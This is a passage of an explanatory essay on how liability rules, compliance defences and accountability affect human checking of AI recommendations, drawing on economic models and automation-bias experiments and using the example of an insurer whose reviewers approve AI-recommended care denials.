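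Operator liability encourages better checking and developer liability encourages better AI, so society has to choose between them. If the AI starts out 50% reliable, the total gain is about $1,120 per file under operator liability and $990 under developer liability, so checking matters more. At 80%, the totals are about $2,040 and $2,190, so improving the AI matters more. With these figures, the two rules produce equal gains at a starting reliability of about 65%.

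De Chiara and colleagues conclude more generally that operator liability can be the better rule only if it leads to worthwhile checking. It cannot do so if checking is too expensive or reveals too little, as with Selbst's examples of errors that humans cannot see, or if the system is already so reliable that checking costs more than it saves. Developer liability is also better for acts that would be worth taking without any advice, because the operator then makes the same decisions under either rule. Courts could divide the loss between the operator and the developer, but increasing the operator's share weakens the developer's reason to improve the system.

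On this view, operator liability suits a moderately reliable AI system whose errors a person can find at reasonable cost, and the case for developer liability grows as the system becomes more reliable at the particular task. A system may be excellent at summarising medical files but still too poor at predicting falls for an insurer to stop checking its predictions.

The case for moving liability to developers depends largely on the assumption that buyers cannot tell how accurate a system is. If they could, a liable expert would pay more for a better system, and operator liability would produce the right amount of both checking and investment in accuracy. An insurer could get some idea of a system's accuracy before buying it by testing it on old claims with known outcomes. Such tests, or independent ones that buyers trust, would weaken the case for developer liability.

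Contracts could also shift the loss. De Chiara and colleagues mention Microsoft's promise to protect paying customers if copyright holders sue them over its AI software's output. They suggest such a promise can attract customers and commit a developer to avoiding the problem, since it will have to pay. Other developers disclaim responsibility and tell users to verify the output. The model leaves out most such bargaining, partly because some laws, including the EU's product liability rules, forbid firms to contract out of liability.

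### Two ways an improvement can backfire

When an AI system improves, its user may stop checking it while checking is still worthwhile. Suppose the developer is liable and each wrongly denied patient costs the insurer $20,000 in reputational damage. The insurer checks recommended denials until the system's reliability reaches about 83%, when the reputational damage it expects to avoid no longer justifies the effort. If it also counted the harm to patients, it would keep checking up to about 96%. An improvement that moves the system from just below 83% to just above it therefore ends the checking too early. De Chiara and colleagues show that the total gain can fall as a result, because the lost checking was worth more than the improvement.

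Better human reviewers can also lead a developer to make its AI less accurate. When the developer is liable, it pays only for the errors that reviewers miss. If they catch 80% of hallucinations, an extra percentage point of reliability saves the developer $6 per file, compared with $30 without review. If they catch 90%, it saves $3. Some reduction in accuracy may be sensible when reviewers catch more errors. But the developer ignores the cost of the checks and of discarding good recommendations, so it may let accuracy fall too far, and an employer that trains its reviewers well could end up with a worse system.

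### Making the developer pay only if the expert checked

De Chiara and colleagues also consider a compromise, making the expert liable if the expert failed to check and the developer liable otherwise. This gives the expert a stronger reason to check than either of the simpler rules. It can also keep the developer investing in accuracy. But if the system is so reliable that the expert doesn't check, the developer isn't liable and has no reason to improve it.

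The compromise works well only if a court can see what the check found, or if the expert cares enough about their reputation. Otherwise, an expert may check a recommendation, discover that it is a hallucination and follow it anyway, because the check has already moved the liability to the developer. The insurer would then be paying a reviewer to open the file, find the nurse's note and still approve the denial.

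Even if the court can see the check's result, the rule can encourage useless checking. When an act is worth taking without advice, the expert may check only to escape liability. This incentive is stronger when the check is worse at finding errors, because a check protects the expert only if it finds no error.

### Operators who trust the system too much

The expert in that model knows how reliable to expect the AI to be. *Advisory algorithms and liability rules* (Obidzinski and Oytana, 2022) studies an operator who can see how good an AI system is compared with others but overestimates the accuracy of all of them.

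If the operator has no such bias, making the operator fully liable works well. This operator, unlike the buyers in De Chiara and colleagues' model, can tell when quality improves and will pay more for it, so the developer has good reason to invest.

This bias makes the operator undervalue improvements. Suppose the operator always estimates accuracy as halfway between the truth and 100%. If true accuracy rises from 80% to 90%, the estimate rises only from 90% to 95%. The operator thinks the improvement prevents half as many errors as it does, and will pay only half as much for it. The developer therefore invests too little in accuracy. The developer can also charge more than the system is worth, because the operator overestimates how accurate it is.

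Making the developer fully liable restores its incentive to invest but removes the operator's incentive to think through the decision. Obidzinski and Oytana prove that the operator then never makes what they call a "judgment effort". If an AI predicts whether a patient has cancer, for example, the doctor's judgment effort is working out whether an expensive treatment would benefit this patient if the cancer is present. This doesn't check the prediction, but it still prevents harm because it sometimes leads the doctor to choose the safe option when the prediction is wrong.

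If the operator's effort is worth its cost, Obidzinski and Oytana recommend giving the operator just enough liability to keep making that effort and the developer the rest. If the effort is too costly, they recommend that the developer bear all the liability.

A negligence rule for developers can do better. A developer whose system falls below a set quality standard pays for all the harm. If the system meets the standard, the developer pays nothing and the operator is fully liable. In the model, this generally gives both sides the right incentives. But Obidzinski and Oytana warn that a court or regulator may not know the right standard. If it is too low, the operator's bias hides the poor quality. If it is too high, the developer may prefer to ignore the standard and pay for the harm, and an operator who expects this has no reason to make the effort.

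### Operators who stop paying attention

An operator may also know that an AI system is imperfect but find it hard to stay alert. *Artificial intelligence, inattention and liability rules* (Obidzinski and Oytana, 2024) models a system, such as a partly self-driving car, that handles some situations alone and needs a person for the rest. In the model, as the system handles more situations, the person steps in less often, pays less attention and does more damage when they do.

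In their example, which uses arbitrary units of cost, each intervention by the person costs 40 in effort, plus the expected harm.

| AI autonomy | Chance that the person must step in | Expected harm when stepping in | Cost of development | Total expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 10 | 0 | 50 |
| Low | 60% | 20 | 5 | 41 |
| High | 20% | 30 | 25 | 39 |

High autonomy is best overall, although the person is least attentive. Expected harm is 20% × 30 = 6, compared with 12 for low autonomy and 10 without the AI.

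A quarter of the users in the example are naive and do not realise that their inattention can cause harm. They see no safety benefit in the AI and will pay only for the effort it saves them. If users bear all the harm and the developer sets a price that naive users will accept, it earns 11 from the low-autonomy system and 7 from the high-autonomy one, so it builds the low-autonomy system, which is worse. If the developer bears all the harm, it loses 1 on the low-autonomy system and earns 1 on the high-autonomy one.

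But the liable developer could earn 2 by raising the price of the high-autonomy system and selling only to users who understand their limits. The other quarter of users would go without the AI and cause more harm than they would with it. If development cost a little more, the developer might not build the system at all. Liability that improves the AI can therefore also keep it from people who would be safer with it.

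Obidzinski and Oytana then let users choose how much effort to put into staying alert, and assume that all of them understand their limits. Users pay more attention when they bear more of the harm, but this effect weakens as the system becomes more autonomous. All else being equal, a user who has to step in 60% of the time benefits three times as much from being alert as one who has to step in 20% of the time. This is discouraging for jobs like Vasquez's, in which the operator rarely needs to act, because a larger penalty may produce little extra attention once failures have become rare.

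### The missing employer

De Chiara and colleagues and Obidzinski and Oytana all model the user of the AI as one decision-maker, who buys the system, makes the effort and pays for the harm. This fits a doctor in private practice or a person driving their own car, but not the insurer, which buys the system and sets the quota while a reviewer does the checking. Sykes, Kornhauser and Shavell separate the employer from the worker, but their models have no AI developer whose investment depends on who pays.

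De Chiara and colleagues assume that both the expert and the developer can pay for any harm, and say that the best rule would change if either could not. A reviewer with $50,000 in assets could pay for $20,000 of harm but not for $1 million. If operator liability put the expert's share on the reviewer alone, it would bring back the problem that vicarious liability is meant to solve. The older models imply that the insurer should bear most of that share, though none of these models works out the best division among reviewer, insurer and developer.

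The newer models also leave out how the insurer gets its reviewers to check. In the earlier table, checking 1,000 files is worth almost $900,000 to a liable insurer. The insurer can easily see how long a file was open and whether the reviewer ticked the box, but not whether the reviewer thought about the nurse's note. If it rewards reviewers for time spent and boxes ticked, they may keep files open and tick boxes without checking. Planting errors in some files would help, because a reviewer who misses 18 out of 20 is plainly not checking.

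Sometimes the reviewer would gladly check a file, but the insurer prevents it. A lone expert who bears all the harm has no reason to spend only six seconds on a file that needs ten minutes. An employer may have a reason to set a six-second quota if the quota makes the reviewer's mistake excusable and so defeats the vicarious liability claim against the employer. This problem doesn't arise in the models because they assume that whoever is liable pays whenever harm occurs. In practice, an employer's liability often depends on how much of its care or carelessness a court can see.

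## Why can a liability rule produce records instead of checking?

A court can easily see that an insurer's reviewers took a course on automation bias and signed every denial, but it can't easily see how carefully they read the files. If certificates and signatures are enough to avoid liability, the insurer has a financial reason to pay for them rather than for careful reading.

### Care that a court cannot observe

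In the simplest economic model, strict liability and negligence lead to the same amount of care. *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (Shavell, 2002) gives an example in which an accident would cause a loss of 100 and has a 15% probability without care. Moderate care costs 3 and lowers the probability to 10%, while high care costs 6 and lowers it to 8%. The cost of care plus the expected loss is 15 with no care, 13 with moderate care and 14 with high care, so moderate care is best.

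A strictly liable firm bears these totals, so it chooses moderate care. Under negligence, a court would set moderate care as the standard. A firm that meets the standard pays only 3, while one that takes no care expects to pay 15, so the firm again chooses moderate care.

Shavell (2005) explains in *Liability for Accidents* that under strict liability a court needs to observe only the harm, while under negligence it must also work out the best level of care and observe the care the defendant took. A court cannot include precautions it cannot observe in its negligence standard, so the defendant has no legal reason to take them. One of Shavell's examples is how often a driver checks the rear-view mirror. A strictly liable driver would check as often as is worthwhile, because the driver pays for any crash that results from not looking.

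Regulators have the same difficulty as courts. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) points out that Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the people overseeing a high-risk system to be able to override it, not just be present. A regulator can see that a firm assigned and trained someone, but Bauer, who runs a compliance consultancy, calls this "a poor proxy" for the ability to override.

Rewarding the care that a court can see may also reduce the care that it cannot see. *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, shows that when an employer can measure only one of a worker's tasks and pays a bonus for it, the worker moves effort to that task from the others. A teacher paid for test scores, for example, may spend less time encouraging curiosity. The paper also shows that a fixed wage can work better than a bonus in such cases, provided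 that workers will do some of the unmeasured work without extra pay.

Suppose a reviewer has ten minutes per file and needs eight to read it properly. A compliance form that takes four minutes leaves only six for reading, so keeping better records makes the checking worse. This argument depends on the two tasks competing for the same time. A form with a field for the date of the patient's last fall might improve checking, because the reviewer has to open the file to find the date. That benefit would disappear if the reviewer let an AI system fill in the form.

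### An example with 100 errors

Suppose a firm's AI system makes 100 errors a year, and each one that gets through causes $20,000 of harm. The firm can pay for real checking or for token checking, in which reviewers barely look at the output. It can also spend $50,000 on records, which catch no errors.

| | Real checking | Token checking |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of checking | $300,000 | $30,000 |
| Errors caught | 80 | 10 |
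| Harm from the remaining errors | $400,000 | $1.8 million |
| Firm's total cost under strict liability | $700,000 | $1.83 million |
| Firm's total cost under negligence, with records, if a court sees only the records | $350,000 | $80,000 |

Under strict liability, the firm chooses real checking and doesn't buy the records, because they would not reduce what it pays.

Under negligence, the records are worth more to the firm than the checking. If a court sees only the records, a firm that checks properly but keeps none could lose every case and pay $700,000 in all. A firm with records pays no damages, whether its checking is proper or token. It therefore chooses token checking with records, which costs $80,000, and victims bear $1.8 million of harm.

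Token checking is risky for the firm, because a former employee might reveal how little checking took place, or a lawyer might notice that reviewers approved a file every six seconds. If the firm then had to pay for all 90 remaining errors, token checking would cost $80,000 plus $1.8 million times the probability of exposure. Real checking would be cheaper only if that probability were above 15%.

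The firm would probably have to pay for all 90, because real checking would have caught 70 of them, and each victim can therefore show a 78% chance that checking would have prevented the harm. Under the loss-of-chance rule, each victim would get only 78% of the loss, and the exposure probability would have to exceed about 19%.

In states that follow the admission rule, a lawsuit is less likely to expose token checking, because the plaintiff's lawyers may never see the documents that would reveal it.

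The calculations so far assume that every victim sues. In practice, many people may never learn that an AI system was involved, or may find a lawsuit too expensive. This makes strict liability less effective too, because real checking is then cheaper only if more than about 19% of victims sue. Under negligence, the share who sue multiplied by the probability of exposure must exceed 15%. If half the victims sue, that probability must be above 30%. If 15% or fewer sue, even certain exposure would not make real checking cheaper.

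A vicarious claim depends on the reviewer's carelessness, and the employer holds most of the evidence, so records can also defeat the claim. Kraakman reports the economists Chu and Qian's point that this gives employers a strong reason to withhold what they learn from monitoring their staff. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell have proposed making firms strictly liable, whether or not an employee was negligent. That would weaken the reason to withhold evidence, but would not remove it if monitoring still made the firm more likely to lose.

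A firm could also accept strict liability by contract. Bauer argues that a provider can show its human checking is real only by promising to pay when the checking fails. In the example, this promise would cost a firm with real checking $400,000 a year and a firm with token checking $1.8 million, so customers could take it as a sign of real checking. But if customers can prove only half of the failures, the promised payment has to be twice the loss to compensate them fully on average. American courts generally refuse to enforce agreed damages far above the loss.

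### When monitoring creates evidence

Strict liability has its own weakness because, as Arlen pointed out, monitoring can produce evidence against the firm. In *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, Arlen and Kraakman (1997) analyse when this stops firms from monitoring and what rule would work better. They write mainly about deliberate wrongs such as fraud, but say their conclusions about the structure of liability also apply to accidents governed by strict liability.

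Arlen and Kraakman distinguish between preventing wrongs and policing them. Preventive measures reduce wrongdoing without making the authorities more likely to catch the firm. An example would be giving reviewers ten minutes per file instead of six seconds. Strict liability is good at encouraging these measures because the firm knows its own operations better than a court does and can choose the ones that work best.

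Strict liability can discourage employers from using policing measures, such as recording how long each file stays open, because these measures make it more likely that someone will discover a wrong.

In Arlen and Kraakman's example, five employees break the law if the firm does not monitor them, and the authorities have a one in five chance of detecting each offence, so the firm expects to pay one fine. With monitoring, only three employees break the law, but the chance of detecting each offence rises to one in two. The firm now expects to pay one and a half fines plus the cost of monitoring, so it doesn't monitor. Because monitoring increases the number of fines the firm expects to pay, a larger fine would discourage it further.

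Their example is a securities firm that might record its brokers' phone calls to discourage fraud. The recordings could also help prosecutors prove any fraud that still happened. In the Princeton Newport case, the government obtained evidence of alleged wrongdoing from the trading firm's own documents and taped calls.

A strictly liable firm may also be tempted to announce monitoring and not do it. In the same example, if employees believed the announcement, only three would break the law and the probability of detection would stay at one in five, so the firm would expect to pay only 0.6 of a fine. But employees who understood this incentive would not believe the announcement. An insurer that tells reviewers it rechecks a sample of their approvals has the same credibility problem, because the reviewers may have no way of knowing whether it does.

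### AI logs as evidence against the firm

Software can record almost everything about a review, including what the AI system recommended, which pages the reviewer opened and for how long. An insurer could use these logs to find reviewers who approve denials after six seconds. The stroke patient's lawyer could get them too, since each side in an American civil case can usually demand relevant records from the other.

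Suppose the firm with 100 errors is strictly liable, but only 20% of victims win compensation. Real checking would cost it $380,000 in total and token checking $390,000, so it would narrowly prefer real checking.

Now suppose that real checking requires detailed logs, because managers cannot otherwise tell who is checking, and that the $300,000 includes the cost of the logs. The logs also help victims trace their injuries to the AI system's errors, which raises the share who win from 20% to 50%. Real checking now costs the firm $500,000 in total, so token checking without logs is cheaper. Even a rise to 23% would change the firm's choice.

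Once a firm expects a lawsuit, American courts can penalise it for destroying relevant evidence, but this gives the firm no reason to create that evidence. It could keep the sign-offs, which help its defence, and not record the time spent on each file, though a jury might find the omission suspicious. Under negligence, a careful firm does have a reason to keep detailed logs, because they may be the best proof of its care. Logs are riskiest for firms that suspect their checking is poor or don't know how good it is.

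The EU's AI Act will also require firms that use high-risk systems to keep the automatically generated logs they control for at least six months. Bauer notes that the EU has postponed most of the high-risk obligations until December 2027.

Ramakrishnan similarly expects the threat of tort liability to discourage developers from investigating and disclosing the risks of their most advanced models. This is worrying because society relies heavily on developers to discover those risks. Ramakrishnan concludes that liability after the fact is not enough, and that government bodies or neutral experts should be able to check that developers are investigating the risks properly.

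Lawmakers could instead stop plaintiffs from using what a firm learns by monitoring itself. Arlen and Kraakman report that by the end of 1996 at least 18 states had some form of privilege for companies' environmental audits. They object that such a privilege also keeps the information from being used against guilty employees. In the stroke patient's case, a privilege could prevent the patient from using the best evidence that the reviewer spent six seconds on the file.

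### Arlen and Kraakman's mixed rule

Arlen and Kraakman prefer to combine strict liability with a duty to monitor. The firm always pays for wrongs that come to light, but pays much less if it properly monitored its staff, investigated suspected wrongs and reported what it found. Each penalty equals the harm divided by the probability that the firm has to pay.

In the 100-error example, a firm without logs pays 20% of its victims, so the penalty per paid victim would be $20,000 ÷ 0.2 = $100,000. A firm with real checking and logs pays 50%, so its penalty would be $20,000 ÷ 0.5 = $40,000. Token checking would cost 18 × $100,000 plus $30,000, or $1.83 million, and real checking would cost 10 × $40,000 plus $300,000, or $700,000. These totals are the same as under strict liability when every victim gets compensation. The logs no longer deter the firm from real checking, because the lower penalty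 offsets the greater chance of paying.

The firm still pays something even if its monitoring is excellent. This gives it a reason to take preventive measures that no court would think to require, and to stop using the AI system for work where the remaining errors cost more than the system saves.

Ordinary compensation cannot produce these penalties because it covers only the victim's loss, so a legislature would have to allow multiplied damages or add fines. Kraakman also reports that Daniel Fischel and Alan Sykes oppose adding any negligence standard to strict liability, because courts will sometimes misjudge a firm's monitoring and make the firm pay more than the harm it caused. Kraakman responds by proposing to lower the penalty that every firm has to pay.

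Courts would also have to distinguish good monitoring from bad. Arlen and Kraakman expect that courts usually can, and give the example of a court reviewing a broker's recordings to see whether the firm taped every call. But they acknowledge that human effort is harder to assess than equipment such as video cameras. Checking an AI system's output is largely human effort, so their rule may be harder to apply there than to taped calls.

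### Cosmetic compliance

Krawiec is much less confident in courts, and argues in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* that firms can easily imitate the signs of an effective compliance programme, while courts and regulators struggle to tell whether a programme works, especially after something has gone wrong. If the law rewards those signs, some firms will reduce their liability without reducing misconduct. Honest firms will have to buy the same programmes to protect themselves, just as the firm with real checking has to spend $50,000 on records that catch nothing.

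Krawiec's 2003 review of the evidence found little sign that such programmes changed behaviour. In one study, 57 employees interviewed at four large Canadian companies could not give specific examples of their company's ethics code changing what they did. Krawiec found only three large studies of the kind of programme that US federal sentencing guidelines recommend, and none showed that it reduced violations. In one, companies with more of the recommended features had more wilful and repeated breaches of workplace safety law.

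That correlation does not show that the programmes caused breaches, because companies with bad safety records have more reason to adopt them. In addition, most of the studies Krawiec reviewed concern misconduct or discrimination rather than missed errors. A course that fails to stop managers breaking safety law might still teach a reviewer where an AI system tends to make mistakes.

Fear of creating evidence can make training worse. In *Stender v. Lucky Stores* (1992), a federal court admitted as evidence the examples of gender stereotypes that managers had given at a consultant's request. Krawiec reports that advisers came to recommend a more "sterilized" version of diversity training, in which managers avoid saying anything a plaintiff could use. An insurer's lawyers might similarly discourage a frank session on how often its reviewers miss the AI system's errors, although the reviewers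 may need to hear this most.

Consultants now also advise firms on keeping records of AI risk. In *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, Monroy advises companies that use autonomous systems to document their risk controls, since jurors may treat unexpected AI behaviour as foreseeable and as evidence of poor safeguards. The advice is sensible for a firm with good controls, but a firm with poor ones could follow it too.

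### Is there a case for a compliance defence?

A compliance defence removes or reduces an employer's liability if the employer had adequate preventive policies and procedures. American law has versions of this defence, including in some workplace harassment cases. The best argument for it is that, without it, a firm that monitors its staff may pay more than a firm that does not. A firm that needs proof of monitoring for its defence also has a reason to carry out the monitoring it announces. Arlen and Kraakman add that even a badly defined duty will produce some monitoring, whereas strict liability may produce none.

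How well the defence works depends on how much liability it removes. The table uses the same 100 errors, and assumes that 20% of victims win if the firm has no detailed logs and 50% win if it has them. It also includes a firm that spends $50,000 on cosmetic records, which satisfy the court but do not increase the number of victims who win.

| Rule | Real checking with logs | Token checking, no records | Token checking, cosmetic records |
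|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | $500,000 | $390,000 | $440,000 |
| Complete defence | $300,000 | $390,000 | $80,000 |
| Defence that cuts damages by 60% | $380,000 | $390,000 | $224,000 |
| Arlen and Kraakman's rule | $700,000 | $1.83 million | $800,000 |

With no defence, the firm chooses token checking and keeps no records. Either form of the defence makes real checking cheaper than token checking without records, as its supporters intend, but cosmetic records are cheaper still, as Krawiec would predict. Only Arlen and Kraakman's rule makes real checking the cheapest choice, and by only $100,000 over cosmetic records. It does so because a firm that deceives the court about its monitoring still pays $40,000 to each victim who wins.

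In this example, a complete defence could still work if courts recognised cosmetic records in more than about 61% of the claims that victims could otherwise win. Sign-offs and certificates do little to help a court tell whether a record is cosmetic. A defence that required a firm to show how many planted errors its reviewers had caught would be harder to satisfy with cosmetic records, because the firm would have to falsify the results as well as the paperwork.

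## Does the prospect of blame make people check AI output better?

Liability can improve checking only if people who check AI output take more care when someone will have to answer for the errors. The economic models rest on this assumption. Psychologists have tested it since the 1990s, usually by telling some participants that they will have to justify their decisions, or by paying for right answers and charging for wrong ones. Such pressure usually reduces errors, but people under it still accept a lot of wrong advice, and an early test on professional pilots found no significant effect.

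### Students and pilots

*Automation*, a report for NASA by Skitka, describes an experiment in which 80 students flew a simple flight simulation. They followed a moving target with a joystick while watching a map and several gauges. Half of them had a computer aid that announced events and recommended responses. The aid failed to announce 6 of 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them, although the researchers had told them the aid could be wrong and the gauges were always right.

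The students estimated that the aid was right about 82% of the time, when it was actually right 94% of the time, so overconfidence in the aid does not explain these errors. Relying on it was also mostly sensible, since students with the aid responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events and students without it to 84.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and Automation Bias*, used a similar simulation to test whether accountability reduces errors. They held some students accountable for their overall performance, some for the accuracy of their decisions, and others for their speed or their joystick work. Students who were accountable for overall performance or accuracy made fewer omission and commission errors. An insurer that grades its reviewers on files closed per hour is holding them accountable for speed, so these results don't suggest that its reviewers will make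 fewer errors.

Shah and Bliss (2017) report a similar benefit in *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*. They gave 52 students a simulated combat task with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the worse aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared among those held accountable.

In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had professional pilots fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Making the pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance, perhaps because professionals already feel so responsible that an experimenter can add little. Pilots who said they already felt accountable did double-check the automation more often, but this is only a correlation. Careful pilots may both feel more accountable and check more.

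In *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, Wilkins (2019) points out two limitations of the research on students. The experimenter acted as an authority figure and was present throughout, which few workplaces can copy, and nobody knows how long the effect lasts. Wilkins told half of 40 participants to expect an interview after a computer game and the other half that nobody was collecting data. The two groups played differently even with no authority figure present, but Wilkins calls the results inconclusive.

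### Accountability for outcomes and for process

Psychologists distinguish between accountability for how a decision turns out (outcome accountability) and accountability for how it was reached (process accountability). An insurer would use outcome accountability if it penalised a reviewer for every denial that later proved wrong. It would use process accountability if a senior nurse picked files at random and asked the reviewer to explain each decision, right or wrong.

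Lerner and Tetlock's 1999 review favours process accountability. They concluded that people think most carefully when they learn before deciding that they will have to explain themselves to a well-informed audience that cares about accuracy and about how they reached the decision, and whose views they do not know. People who know what the audience wants to hear tend to say it, and those who have already decided tend to defend their decision. Sluga later revisits the question of whether scrutiny of the process leads to more accurate judgments than a strict focus on outcomes in *Hour of Judgment*, a dissertation on accountability.

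Strict liability resembles outcome accountability, while negligence resembles process accountability because it depends on how much care the defendant took. This comparison might suggest that negligence produces more careful checking, but Shavell's analysis of unobservable care implies the opposite.

But the comparison is loose, because under respondeat superior the employer pays even if it was not careless. An employer responds to liability by looking for the cheapest way to reduce what it pays, not by thinking harder because it expects an interview. If process accountability makes reviewers more careful, an employer that is liable for outcomes has a reason to use it on its staff. The psychological research is therefore compatible with strict liability for the firm.

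Negligence law is also an odd form of process accountability. Courts examine a decision only after someone has been hurt, often years later, when jurors already know the outcome. Nobody sues over a correct denial, even if the reviewer approved it in six seconds. A court may also see little more than the reviewer's signature, whereas Lerner and Tetlock's ideal audience asks for reasons.

### When wrong answers cost money

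Some recent experiments come closer to liability by charging participants for errors. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked more than 3,000 people six hard questions about details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle. They chose questions that their AI system almost always got wrong. Participants could always decline to answer, much as a reviewer might pass a difficult file to a colleague.

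In three of the five experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. In the second of these three, which had 843 participants, the researchers reminded them of the stakes before every question. With money at stake, people who could consult the AI did so for an average of 4.5 of the six questions, compared with 5.3 without stakes. They declined to answer 8% of the time, compared with 2% without stakes. But people with the same stakes and no AI declined 41% of the time.

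The penalty was large enough to matter to anyone trying to make money from the task. People with both the AI and the stakes answered 16% of questions correctly and 76% wrongly, so they lost an average of 6 cents per question. They could have avoided any loss by declining every question. People without the AI lost about half a cent per question.

Shaw and Nave (2026) found a larger improvement with rewards and feedback. They gave 450 people logic puzzles with tempting wrong answers, and an AI assistant that was right on some puzzles and confidently wrong on others. One group received 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and was told immediately whether each answer was right. Among participants who consulted the assistant, this group rejected 42% of its wrong answers, compared with 20% in the group without rewards or feedback. They also accepted slightly more of its right answers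 (92% compared with 88%), so they were better at telling good advice from bad, not just more suspicious.

The table shows the share of questions people answered correctly in these experiments. The figures with AI are for questions on which its advice was wrong or almost always wrong.

| Experiment | No AI, no incentive | No AI, incentive | AI, no incentive | AI, incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marcoccia and colleagues, AI on request | 28% | 27% | 11% | 16% |
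| Marcoccia and colleagues, AI advice always shown | 27% | 27% | 7% | 14% |
| Shaw and Nave, incentive plus feedback | 42% | 64% | 31% | 46% |

In every row, the incentive helped people who had the AI, but they still did worse than people with the same incentive and no AI. Shaw and Nave's design cannot separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback. This matters to employers because a reviewer at an insurer may never learn which denials were wrong. Marcoccia and colleagues did not record whether participants looked for the answer elsewhere, so their result shows that people used the AI less and followed it less often, but not that they checked more.

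In an earlier experiment, *Raising the Stakes* (2024), online workers tried to spot fake reviews with an AI system's help. Those who stood to lose more money were better at discounting the system's wrong advice.

No participant in these experiments risked a lawsuit, a criminal charge or the loss of a job, and the sums at stake were tiny. A larger penalty might have a stronger effect, or it might mainly lead people to protect themselves.

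### Do training and experience help?

Doctors are also prone to automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

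In another experiment, which Bauer cites, 40 clinicians diagnosed knee injuries from scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. Because this is a share of errors rather than of all diagnoses, it could be high even if the clinicians made few errors.

Doctors trained in AI can still be misled by its errors. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) randomly gave AI-trained doctors in Pakistan AI advice either with or without errors, and left them free to ignore it. The wrong advice lowered diagnostic accuracy by 14 percentage points, according to KAUST's *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026), a summary of a talk on this research.

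KAUST describes the comparison group as unassisted, but according to the trial's abstract, that group received error-free AI advice. If so, the 14-point drop includes both the harm done by bad advice and the loss of good advice, and the drop compared with having no AI could be smaller.

The trial shows that trained doctors can still be misled, but it doesn't show whether training helped, because it had no untrained group. A more encouraging result has the same problem. KAUST credits "a structured AI literacy intervention" with raising diagnostic accuracy by 27.5 points. But every doctor would first complete at least ten hours of training, according to the registry entry for what appears to be the same trial (Akhtar, 2025, *Diagnostic Reasoning With and Without AI Support*). The trial had 60 doctors (*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*)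 and compared those who could use ChatGPT with those who could not, so it measured the benefit of the software.

An older experiment by Skitka, Mosier and colleagues (2000), *Automation Bias and Errors*, did vary the training. Teaching people specifically about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. Such a course might help the insurer's reviewers reject a wrong recommendation to deny care, but might not help them notice a danger sign that the system had failed to flag. In the same experiment, two-person crews did no better than people working alone, so an employer should not assume that a second reader will catch much if both readers see the same AI output.

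The evidence supports a duty to provide training more specific than a general course on AI. A trial in which everyone had the same training cannot help a patient prove that better training would have prevented an injury, or help an employer argue that its course made reviewers safe. A more useful trial would train a randomly chosen half of the group and then give everyone some wrong advice.

Experience seems to protect people from automation bias more reliably than courses do. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with 20 radiology residents, residents further along in their training were much less prone to it. The sample was small and the residents read case descriptions rather than images, but the mammogram experiment found an effect in the same direction. An insurer can hire experienced nurses, but an afternoon course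 cannot give a new reviewer the same experience.

### Workload, time pressure and rare errors

The employer directly controls its operators' workload and time limits. It can also influence how often they encounter errors by choosing which AI system to use and which cases to send for review.

In a separate test of time pressure with 485 participants, Shaw and Nave found that a 30-second limit per puzzle cut the share of correct answers from 52% to 39% among people with access to the AI. The limit did not make people who consulted the AI much more likely to follow it when it was wrong, since they already did so about three-quarters of the time without a limit. But even someone who suspects that a recommendation is wrong needs time to find the right answer, and under the limit, frequent users of the AI solved only 12% of the puzzles on which it was wrong, down from 20%.

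The stroke patient's reviewer had six seconds rather than thirty, and a larger penalty could not have made up for the missing time. Gaube and colleagues warn about oversight that makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to prevent it.

Reviewers also monitor less well when they have other work to do, such as answering phones or filling in forms. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) asked people to watch for failures in an automated system while they steered and managed fuel in a flight simulation. People caught far fewer failures when the automation was consistently reliable than when its reliability varied. The difference disappeared when monitoring was their only task.

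Rare errors are harder to catch than common ones. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people search images for tools, in a task modelled on baggage screening. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. An operator who checks a very accurate AI system faces much the same task, though the study did not involve AI.

Errors are harder to spot when they are rare. Most experiments on AI advice avoid this problem by making the AI wrong unusually often. The AI was wrong on 30% of the later mammograms in one study and on almost all of the film questions in another. If an insurer's system gets one denial in ten wrong, or one in a hundred, its reviewers will probably find errors harder to spot than participants in those studies did, unless the insurer adds deliberate errors to the cases they review.

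Employers can also change the reviewer's task. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify, and that explanations do not reliably prevent this and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. Splitting the task into parts may work better. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), participants who saw an AI model's two best answers adopted its suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. Participants who answered smaller parts of a question without seeing the model's answers did not show the same over-reliance. An insurer could ask a reviewer to record the patient's recent falls and living arrangements before revealing the recommendation. This would take longer than six seconds, so the insurer would also need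 to lower the quota.

### Following the AI for protection

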